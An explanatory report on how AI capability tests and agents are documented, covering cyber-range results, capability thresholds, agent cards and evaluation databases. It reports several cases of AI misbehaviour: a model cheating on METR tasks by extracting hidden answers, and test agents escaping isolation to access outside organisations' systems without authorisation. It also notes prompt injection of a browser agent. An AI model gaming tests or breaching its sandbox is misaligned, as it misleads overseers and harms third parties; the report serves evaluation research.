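The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers give models different tools in isolated exercises, which makes their results hard to compare. A model may also have seen the solutions to public exercises during training.

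The computing budget can decide the result of a test. Testers usually set it in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers six exercises that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the limit, it solved all six every time.

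AISI keeps the limit low because, without it, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't measure how long a task they can handle. The low limit helps track progress over time, but it understates what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

A report can give a model's success rate, its token budget and the scope of the result in one sentence. AISI, for example, estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in the test. The human times are less certain than the figure suggests, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It had only a few timings for the six longest tasks, so the comparison with people is weakest on the tasks that matter most for the newest models.

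### Three successes in ten

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range. The May report added results for a newer version of the model and for GPT-5.5. It also added a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment.

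| Model | Range | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

These intervals use the Wilson method and treat the attempts as independent. The exact method used in the first section gives slightly wider intervals. If a developer reports only "30%" without the counts, readers can't calculate an interval by either method, so they can't tell how uncertain the figure is. If the model had completed 30 of 100 attempts, the Wilson interval would narrow to about 22% to 40%.

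The rise from three to six successes is weak evidence of a real difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. If both had the same true success rate, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

The result on the second range makes it more likely that the progress was real, because the April version had failed to finish Cooling Tower. Both versions also had the same name, so if a report gives only "Claude Mythos Preview", readers can't tell which result applies.

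It also helps to know how far unsuccessful attempts got. The April version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. On Cooling Tower, the April version got stuck in the office network before it reached the industrial equipment. AISI points out that this failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, but readers might have concluded that it was if the result had been reported only as "not completed".

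More attempts on the same range would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how well the model performs on a different network. AISI had only two ranges in May, and neither had active defenders or penalties for actions that would set off security alerts. The institute therefore concluded only that the April version could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

### A harder network

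AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models. By December it had a harder range, Zero Energy, which *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the Astra models' results and those of The Last Ones. Reporting the interrupted attempt also matters, because some readers may prefer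 to count it as a failure.

The conditions are harder to interpret than the score. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Automated protection was running on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software updates dated from before September 2026.
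- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- The models' safeguards were off.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Listing the test conditions can therefore make a result more worrying as well as less.

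Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring the models' ability, but the result can't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The Frontier Model Forum says developers often test a model before and after they add safeguards, and again close to release. A cyber report should give the results of each test separately and identify the version customers receive.

The December test also measured the cost of success. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 42 attempts would cost about $7,000 with the newer model and $18,000 with the older one. A large developer could easily afford either, so cost does not justify running only ten attempts.

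Later writers can misreport test conditions even when the original report describes them well. Mathur calls Zero Energy a "small, weakly defended company network", but AISI used that description for The Last Ones. Developers could make such mistakes less likely by putting the main conditions in the same table as the score.

### Would STREAM work for cyber tests?

McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, but no cyber version seems to have appeared since they published it. AISI's range reports are one way to test their claim.

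Most of STREAM applies to cyber reports with little change, including the criteria for threat relevance, elicitation, performance and interpretation. STREAM already allows reports on agent tests to give the number of subtasks, such as the 32 steps of The Last Ones, instead of the number of questions. Under the baseline criteria, AISI would have to explain who estimated that The Last Ones takes a person 20 hours, and how they estimated it.

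Six criteria about human and AI graders would usually not apply, because ordinary software can check whether the model reached its goal. For a cyber range with a human baseline, 20 of the 28 criteria would still apply.

Several important details have no criterion of their own, although a careful developer might mention some of them when describing an agent's tools and environment:

1. The network's defences. A report should say what protection was running, what the testers had switched off, how old the software updates were and whether an alert had any consequences.

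2. The starting position. A model that begins inside a network has skipped a step that may be difficult for a real attacker. The report should also say if the starting position was a mistake, as AISI did in December.

3. Whether the designers planted a route. If they did, a solution certainly exists, and a failure tells the reader more about the model. If they didn't, a success is more impressive, but a failure may only mean that the network was secure.

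4. Human help during the run. One hint at the right moment could turn a failure into a success.

5. Incomplete runs. Readers need to know where the model stopped and how the testers treated technical faults.

6. The time and cost of a success. An attack that costs $168 is a different threat from one that costs $168,000.

McCaslin and colleagues are therefore right that the extra criteria would be fairly easy to write, but getting developers to answer them in the same way would be harder. One developer might call a network "hardened" if every update was installed, and another only if a security team was monitoring it. A cyber version of STREAM would need to have developers list the individual defences instead of using such labels.

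### What "High" and "Critical" mean

The same problem affects developers' capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' cyber thresholds usually include versions of two capabilities: significantly helping people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human help.

Testing a model on a cyber range without human help gives direct evidence of whether it can carry out attacks on its own, but measuring how much it helps beginners requires a human uplift study. AISI didn't measure in December how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, so its result is only indirect evidence about beginners.

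The Forum admits that its members haven't agreed on what counts as "significant" help or "state of the art" security. It recommends combining several kinds of test, but says it is still unclear which combination would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Most of the thresholds focus on less skilled attackers, even though the Forum recognises that expert, well-funded groups may be able to do the most harm.

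Companies sometimes use the same word for different levels of capability. Under Microsoft's policy, a model can be "Critical" if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major security flaws. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" doesn't mention low-skilled users. Readers therefore can't assume that two models rated "Critical" by different companies are equally dangerous.

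OpenAI has two relevant levels. By the definitions that the Forum collected in January 2026, a "High" model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools but no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working code to exploit them.
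- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to launch at that level. It described the decision as a precaution. In August it said it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first "Critical" model.

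A precautionary "High" means the developer isn't confident that the model falls below the High threshold, while a confirmed "Critical" means it believes the model has crossed the Critical threshold. A table listing the two models only as "High" and "Critical" would lose this distinction. To meet STREAM's criterion on which results would rule an ability in or out, OpenAI would have to say which result settled the rating or which missing result made it cautious, which would help preserve the distinction.

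Readers also can't tell from the label which of the two "Critical" conditions a model met. The first, finding unknown flaws in many critical systems, is more urgent for a software company, but the second may matter more to a company with an ordinary office network.

AISI's December result is relevant to the second condition because the models developed new techniques when the institute gave them only an objective. This offers some independent support for OpenAI's decision three months earlier. But the condition requires a well-protected target, and readers can disagree about whether a network with strong controls but no security team qualifies.

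### Comparing developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared what eight developers had published about their cyber tests in November 2025.

| Developer and model | Cyber tests described | Threshold or level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two public benchmarks, 23 private exercises, ranges of 25 to 50 machines | No formal cyber threshold |
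| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Isolated exercises, five range scenarios, tests by an outside company | Tracked through continuing monitoring |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Isolated exercises at three levels of difficulty, eight tests of key skills | Passed an early-warning line but reached neither formal level |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Challenges built from threat models | None listed |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Knowledge questions and agent exercises | None |
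| DeepSeek R1, Z.ai GLM-4.6, Alibaba Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The last row doesn't show that these three companies ran no cyber tests, only that the institute found no mention of any.

The fuller reports also have a gap. The institute records human baselines in biology for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but only comparisons with other models in cyber. A reader could learn that a model had improved without learning whether it was as good as a student or a professional. AISI's timings of human experts help to fill this gap, despite their limits.

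Developers also choose different tests, which makes comparison harder still. The Frontier Model Forum gives a partial list of nine benchmarks that its members have cited for cyber capabilities. Seven of them were cited by only one member each. One of the other two, SWE-bench Verified, tests general software repair.

Some of the November entries are out of date. OpenAI has since assigned formal levels to its newer models. The Forum's list, accurate to January 2026, includes an Anthropic threshold for destructive cyber operations, although the Future of Life Institute had found no formal one. Both may be right if Anthropic had described a worrying ability without tying it to a particular level of safeguards.

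The most useful change since then has been outside testing that lets readers compare models from different developers, which the developers' own reports don't allow. AISI ran The Last Ones on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, giving the leading models the same budget of up to 100 million tokens and ten attempts each. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other developers' models.

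Comparing models' abilities does not show how risky they are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that sceptics argue people should worry less about Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on many cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. That is a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but weak evidence that either model is harmless. Safeguards, limited access or a lack of interest among criminals could also explain why no catastrophe happened.

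### What to keep out of the report

Most details that readers need are safe to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a model had ten attempts or that no security team was present. The dangerous details are the route the model took, the code it wrote and any unfixed flaw it found in real software. AISI could report that The Last Ones has 32 steps, and how many each model completed, without explaining how to carry them out.

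A more realistic test can be more dangerous to describe. When designers plant the weaknesses in a practice network, a full account of the attack may reveal little about weaknesses in other networks. But in Zero Energy, the models found routes that the designers hadn't put there, and real networks might have some of the same weaknesses.

Cyber reports are easier to handle than biological ones in one respect, because the hazard often fades. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the update, a description of the flaw does much less harm. A developer could therefore tell the software maker privately, withhold the details from its first report and publish them later. The delay should have an end date so that a developer can't use it to hide an embarrassing result indefinitely. Some organisations will never install the update, so a few details may have to stay private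 for good.

Withholding solutions can also keep a test valid. If AISI published a full solution to one of its ranges, later models might learn it during training, and their success would then be weak evidence that they could attack an unfamiliar network. An independent body could check the solution without making it public.

Whether to publish the time and cost of a successful attack is harder to decide. The figure of $168 might encourage a criminal, but it also helps companies and governments judge how common such attacks could become. Publishing seems better, because a capable attacker can work out the cost by trying, while most of the organisations at risk cannot run the test themselves.

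## AI agents: documenting actions, permissions and autonomy

Testers choose the tools, the starting position and the amount of human help for each run on a cyber range. A company that sells an AI agent makes similar choices for everyday use, and these can affect the agent's risk as much as the choice of model. The fictional hospital's appointment agent would be riskier than its chatbot even if both used the same model, because the agent can cancel operations.

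### One model, many agents

An agent's tools determine what kinds of action it can take, such as sending email or running commands, and its permissions determine which accounts and files those actions can reach. If the agent has a memory, an instruction that an attacker inserts today may change what it does next week. Supervision affects whether anyone notices a problem in time to intervene, and limits such as a spending cap or a maximum number of steps restrict the damage the agent can do before then.

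*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes two products that run on OpenAI's models, ChatGPT Agent and HubSpot's Breeze. ChatGPT Agent browses the web from a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and asks the user before sensitive steps such as paying. Breeze lets a business build agents that work mostly on its own databases. It requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically, such as one triggered by a change to a customer record, can run without approval. ChatGPT Agent is more at risk from hidden instructions on web pages, and Breeze from a badly written rule that silently alters thousands of records. Documentation of the underlying models would not show these differences.

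The risk can also vary within one product. The index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch. Anthropic's Claude Code ranges from level 1 to level 4, depending on whether the user has asked it only to plan or has turned on automatic approval. A single grade for Claude Code would be wrong for many of its users.

*Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for agents, points out that existing documentation is also weak because it describes a system without constraining it. For example, a system card can state that a person approves every payment even if the software does not enforce this.

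### What developers publish about their agents

The index, published in February 2026, is the best evidence on what companies disclose. Its researchers used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then kept 30 that met their criteria at the end of 2025. Each agent had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, change things outside the conversation and handle varied tasks. It also had to be available to people who can't program, and either attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. Twelve of the 30 are chat products with tools, five work mainly through a browser or device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents.

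The researchers recorded 45 fields for each agent in six categories: the product, the company, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, dealings with websites and other people, and safety. They used only public information and ran no tests. Each researcher covered the same fields for every agent, and a second researcher checked the entries.

No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 entries, including 135 of the 240 safety entries. This means 56% of the safety entries were missing, compared with about 8% of the others.

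| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Sandboxing (isolation from other systems) | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| An agent-specific system card | 4 |
| Testing by third parties | 3 |

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which come from only three companies. Four may be too many, since elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues count only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product as having a dedicated card. Their entry for Claude Code suggests why, because it cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but four of those entries refer the reader to the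 Opus card.

A model card can tell a buyer something about an agent built on the model, particularly if the model was tested with similar tools. But the researchers warn that it may falsely reassure buyers and regulators, because dangerous behaviour can depend on an agent's planning, tools and memory. Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, operates at autonomy levels 4 and 5, the highest in the index, but the researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no third-party testing. In 2025, outside security researchers showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command.

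Some of the gaps may be information the researchers missed, so on 12 December 2025 they sent every company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% of the companies replied, and the researchers received and incorporated substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. The response period included Christmas, which probably lowered the response rate, but a company with a published safety test could have sent a link in a few minutes. The index uses "None found" when a search turned up nothing and "None" when the absence was confirmed.

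### Agent cards

Companies need some of the same information about agents their own staff create. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) propose an agent card for this purpose. Both work at Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks. They interviewed ten AI governance specialists who work with companies expanding their use of agents, and drew on a survey of 370 executives.

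The interviewees worried about how agents acquire permissions. An agent usually runs with the access rights of the person who created it. In an example from a healthcare specialist, an employee who is allowed to see patients' health records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't. The colleague can then see the records by asking the agent, without anyone changing the model or breaking into a system, and the hospital's access rules may still look intact.

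The proposed card would therefore include "evidence of least privilege", meaning evidence that the agent can access only what its task requires. Other fields cover the agent's owner, its developer, the tools and other agents it interacts with, its abilities and expected behaviour, a risk assessment and its autonomy level. The table fills in three of the fields for the fictional hospital's appointment agent, using invented entries.

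| Field | An entry that tells the reader little | A more useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting tools | Hospital systems | Reads and changes bookings. Sends text messages to patients |
| Autonomy level | Semi-autonomous | Moves appointments by itself. A receptionist approves every cancellation |
| Evidence of least privilege | Follows our access policy | A review of 30 days of logs found that it never used its access to medical records, so the security team removed it |

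The entries in the middle column would satisfy a form that required only these three headings, so the card's instructions should also require details such as which actions need approval.

Elsayed and Jones want software to fill in much of the card from the platform on which the agent runs. The list of permissions would then be more reliable than one an employee wrote from memory, and a company with thousands of agents could hardly fill in the cards by hand. Software can't easily judge whether the agent needs each permission, though, so someone who understands the task still has to check.

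There is little evidence for the card. Ten interviews are enough to identify a problem but not to show how common it is. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on rule-breaking agents as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. Those answers show demand for controls and records, which a card could describe but not replace. The card is a prototype, and the paper reports no trial of whether it helps people find agents with excessive access.

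It is also an internal company document. A public version would need to be less detailed, because an exact list of an agent's accounts and permissions would help an attacker choose a target. The kinds of tools the agent uses and the approval rules are safer to publish and are enough for most customers.

The name "agent card" may also cause confusion. In the A2A protocol, a set of technical rules that lets agents from different companies work together, an "Agent Card" is a file that lists an agent's skills and web address for other agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes an example in which the "capabilities" entry covers matters such as whether the agent can stream its output. A company could therefore truthfully claim to publish agent cards without disclosing anything about safety.

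### Updating the card when something goes wrong

An agent card describes how an agent is set up, but may not record what has gone wrong with it. The hazard-aware system card, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed in September 2025, focuses on that history. Its hazard log lists the harms the developer has identified, along with their probabilities and the safeguards against them. Each hazard gets an identifier, as software flaws do, and each new version of the card records which hazards the developer has addressed.

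In the worked example, users of a health chatbot find that framing questions around celebrity wellness trends can elicit dangerously wrong medical advice. The developer logs the problem as ASH-2025-0142, makes a separate safety filter more sensitive to such questions, and adds a line to the chatbot's standing instructions. Version 1.3 of the card describes both changes. The underlying model did not change, so its model card would have needed no update even though the product had become safer.

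The example also shows how a changelog can omit the most important information. It records that the developer strengthened the filter, but not how often the trick worked before and after. It labels the change "minor", which might lead a hospital to skip it. An earlier entry records that the developer adjusted the model's parameters to make it faster and that "no safety components were affected". But changing the parameters could alter the chatbot's answers even if the filter stayed the same. A better entry would list the safety tests the developer repeated after the change.

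Sidhpurwala and colleagues would prefer a central body to assign hazard identifiers. They acknowledge that until one exists, each company would assign its own, so two companies could give the same hazard different identifiers. They also expect developers to complain about the work of keeping cards current, and answer that software can generate most of the content for each new release. That should work well for version numbers, but someone still has to notice a new hazard and be willing to publish it.

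Neither proposal is enough on its own for agents. The hazard-aware card treats the agent's architecture as an optional component, so a developer could omit the tools and permissions that made a hazard serious. The agent card has no changelog. If the hospital's appointment agent regained access to medical records in March, a reader investigating a leak in April would need to know when that happened. Changes to permissions therefore belong in the version history alongside changes to the model and the filters.

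### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a complete description of an agent doesn't establish how capable it is, because test results depend on what the testers count as success. A measurement from June 2026 is an especially clear example.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the agent is expected to complete half the time. Length is the time a human expert needs, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works unattended for 10 hours. METR times people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs the agent six times on each. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

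When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

Suppose that, in six runs of one long task, an agent succeeds honestly twice, fails twice and cheats twice. If the testers count cheating as failure, its success rate is two out of six, or 33%. If they discard the runs with cheating, it is two out of four, or 50%. If they count cheating as success, it is four out of six, or 67%. The same runs can therefore put the task below, on or above the 50% line, and across many tasks the choice of how to count cheating moves the whole curve.

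METR normally counts cheating as failure. An entry for the result could look like this:

| Entry | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Counting rule | A run in which the model cheats is a failure |
| How testers find cheating | Automatic and manual checks flag suspicious runs, and several people review them |
| Horizon under this rule | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Horizon without the cheating runs | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
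| Horizon if cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours |
| Reliability | None of the three is a robust measurement |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

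The rule for scoring cheating affects how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put it far ahead of both.

In NIST's default profile, the counting rule would fall under test methods, a recommended entry in the "Evaluation" section, so a developer could publish any of the three numbers without stating the rule and still conform. STREAM comes closer to requiring it because it includes the criteria for success in agent tests among the items to report, but a developer might answer "the agent produces the correct output" without mentioning cheating. A profile for agents should require developers to state the counting rule, the number of runs it affected and the result under each alternative rule.

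The number of cheating runs is also safety information, because a company about to give an agent access to its accounts would want to know how often the agent ignores a task's rules. METR cautions that prompts and task wording can affect this rate, so the report should describe those too.

METR concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. None of the three figures was decisive, and METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and reports that the review did not change its conclusions. But it adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. These terms are as important to readers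 as the test method, and METR sets a good example by putting them at the top of the page.

A horizon measured on software is also a poor guide to other work. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by sight. If that ratio still held, a horizon of 11.3 hours on software would correspond to 7 to 17 minutes on those tasks. A developer that sells a browser agent shouldn't quote the software figure without saying that it was measured on software.

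### When the test reaches the real world

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating mostly spoiled a measurement, but in July 2026 two developers disclosed that agents under test had harmed outside organisations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and reached Hugging Face's systems. After OpenAI first disclosed this on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

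Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the environment. The prompt also contained no limits on where they could look for the hidden text they had to find.

A documentation field for internet access needs to include who checked the access and how, because before the review Anthropic would have entered "none" and believed it. Even a careful check might have missed the problem with OpenAI's models, which exploited a flaw that nobody knew about. The report therefore also needs to record whether anyone was monitoring the runs and whether a model crossed the boundary.

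These details change what a result means. An agent that attacks a real company after its testers have told it everything is simulated may be reckless, confused or both. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, still blames poor operational security but also faults the models for explaining away the evidence and being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. An outsider can't weigh those explanations without knowing the prompt and what the environment allowed.

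The usual summary statistics would not show such events. The three incidents involved six runs, about 0.004% of those Anthropic reviewed, and would barely affect an average score. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, so only the developer's records could have revealed what happened.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow a list of practices, most of which would convert easily into fields:

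- **Boundary:** which systems and networks the agent may reach, and whether any internet access is deliberate.
- **Check:** who verified the isolation before the test, and whether they had the model try to escape under supervision.
- **Instructions:** what the prompt permits and forbids. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over a claim that there is no access, which may turn out to be false.
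- **Solvability:** whether the testers confirmed that the agent could complete the task, since agents often look for other routes when it can't.
- **Monitoring:** whether anyone, or any software, could stop a run while it was happening.

A report should also list any breaches that occurred. It should record any access the testers gave the model deliberately, because they don't always aim to isolate it. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that one of Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had intentionally connected it to the internet. The exact configuration of a test environment should stay private.

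### Is it too early for a standard?

Critics of a standard for agents can point to how quickly the subject is changing. Researchers still disagree about what an agent is, and Staufer and colleagues chose not to adopt a definition. They kept only nine fields unchanged from the index's 2024 edition, added 16 and deleted eight. A formal standard takes years to agree, so the first version could be out of date before anyone used it. NIST also thinks too little work has been published on documenting whole systems.

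Attempts to grade agents support this caution. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates 30 publicly available agents from 0 to 7 on how well their developers have built in safety and reliability, using language models to judge each agent from its code and documentation. For 12 of the 30, the method could not settle on a level because the judges had not seen the necessary files. When the judges looked at the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed the evidence shown. Naik and colleagues, most of whom work for an AI company, say that they have not yet validated the levels.

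A buyer shouldn't rely on a grade that can change with the choice of files, but that is a weak reason not to ask developers for facts. A developer knows whether its agent can send email, which actions need approval, how a user can stop it, and whether anyone tested the agent or only its model. It can disclose all this without an agreed definition of an agent or a maturity scale. Required disclosure would also supply some of the evidence the judges in *AgentStripes* lacked.

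The subjects covered by the index have also changed less than its wording, since another 16 of its fields are revised, split or merged versions of old ones. Staufer and colleagues expect poor reporting to continue without structured requirements or a large coordinated effort by industry. Voluntary improvement is hard to count on, since most companies in their study didn't reply even when the researchers had already filled in the form.

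Documentation rules for agents could reasonably start with a short list of required facts and a fixed date for revising it. The company that sells an agent and the company that sets it up would each have to supply part of the information. For example, HubSpot can describe Breeze's tools and default approvals, but only its customer knows which approvals it has switched off. The seller could complete its part once for each version, and the customer would update its part whenever it changed what the agent may do.

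## Evaluation cards: one format for every test result

Readers can interpret METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol only if they know the rule for counting cheating, and biology and cyber scores also depend on the test conditions. One response is to standardise which facts testers record about how they obtained each score. The invented model's 60% in biology and its 3 network attacks out of 10 would then each have entries for the model version, the tester, the settings and the scoring rule.

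### Two proposals with similar names

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that developers would write about the tests of their own models. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database that software assembles from already published results. Dhar worked on both projects.

| | EvalCards (November 2025) | Evaluation Cards (June 2026) |
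|---|---|---|
| Fields | Types of input and output, languages, capability tests, safety tests, outside risk assessments, footnotes. Each test has a benchmark, metric, score and prompting method | 28 fields, including the benchmark's goals, scoring rules, intended uses and limitations, along with scores, test settings and the tester's relationship to the developer |
| Source of the data | The developer's own documentation | Leaderboards, testing software, benchmark papers and contributions from the public |
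| Intended reader | Anyone choosing or overseeing a model, with or without technical knowledge | Researchers in one view, policymakers and other non-specialists in another |

Dhar and colleagues based their card on a review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting, then filled it in for real models. The card for a small version of OLMo 2, an open model, gives a score of 80.6 on a safety benchmark but no metric, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn what the score measures. The card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base lists 11 capability results, six without a metric, and no safety tests.

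Fixed headings make these gaps easy to see, but the cards mark all of them "N.A". The OLMo card uses this mark both where a test used a different prompting method and where the card has no outside risk assessment to report. In the second case, a reader can't tell whether no outsider assessed the model or the card's writer didn't find an assessment. CISA's rule for parts lists, which separates unknown information from withheld information, would help here too.

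### How the database flags problems

Evaluation Cards combines a shared store of test results called Every Eval Ever, benchmark descriptions that a language model drafts from papers and code repositories, and public catalogues of models. Software matches the different names that these sources use for the same model or benchmark, then files each score by benchmark family, any larger collection the benchmark belongs to, benchmark, part of the benchmark and metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH refers to the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis.

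The system then calculates four signals:

1. **Reproducibility.** The software checks whether a result includes the temperature (a setting for how random the model's answers are) and the maximum length of the output. For agent tests, it also looks for the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. A single missing entry triggers a warning that lists what is missing.

2. **Completeness.** Each of the 28 fields scores 1 if it is filled and 0 if it is empty, or a fraction if it has several parts and only some are filled. A benchmark's completeness is the sum of these scores divided by 28.

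3. **Provenance.** A label shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score. The system also shows whether anyone else reported it and which categories of risk the benchmark relates to.

4. **Comparability.** If a model has several scores on the same benchmark and metric, the software divides the gap between the highest and lowest by the length of the scale. It issues a warning if the answer is above 5%, and lists any differences in the settings. It compares different set-ups and different reporting parties separately.

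GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%, depending on who reported them. The gap is 14.2% of the scale, almost three times the threshold.

The 5% rule is crude because it ignores the size of the test. If one tester saw 3 successes in 10 network attacks and another saw 4, the system would issue a warning, although chance could easily explain the difference. A gap of 4 percentage points on a test with 5,000 questions would almost certainly be real, but wouldn't trigger a warning.

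Mismatched names can also cause false warnings. For Llama 3.2, the database has two scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The score from Hugging Face is 20.9% and the score from Arcadia Impact is 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the scores may be for different models. Ghosh and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that the software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks.

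### What the database found

The corpus covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, according to the paper's abstract (the main text gives 101,955 results). Of the 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5% lack at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test. For agent tests, the evaluation plan and limits are always missing.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a result, so readers can rarely check one tester's result against another's. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). These differences are a strong argument for recording test conditions, though the 181 cases are a tiny part of the corpus and may not be typical.

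For 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of the difference may be because testing software can send its settings to the database automatically, whereas a score copied from a table in a company's announcement comes without them.

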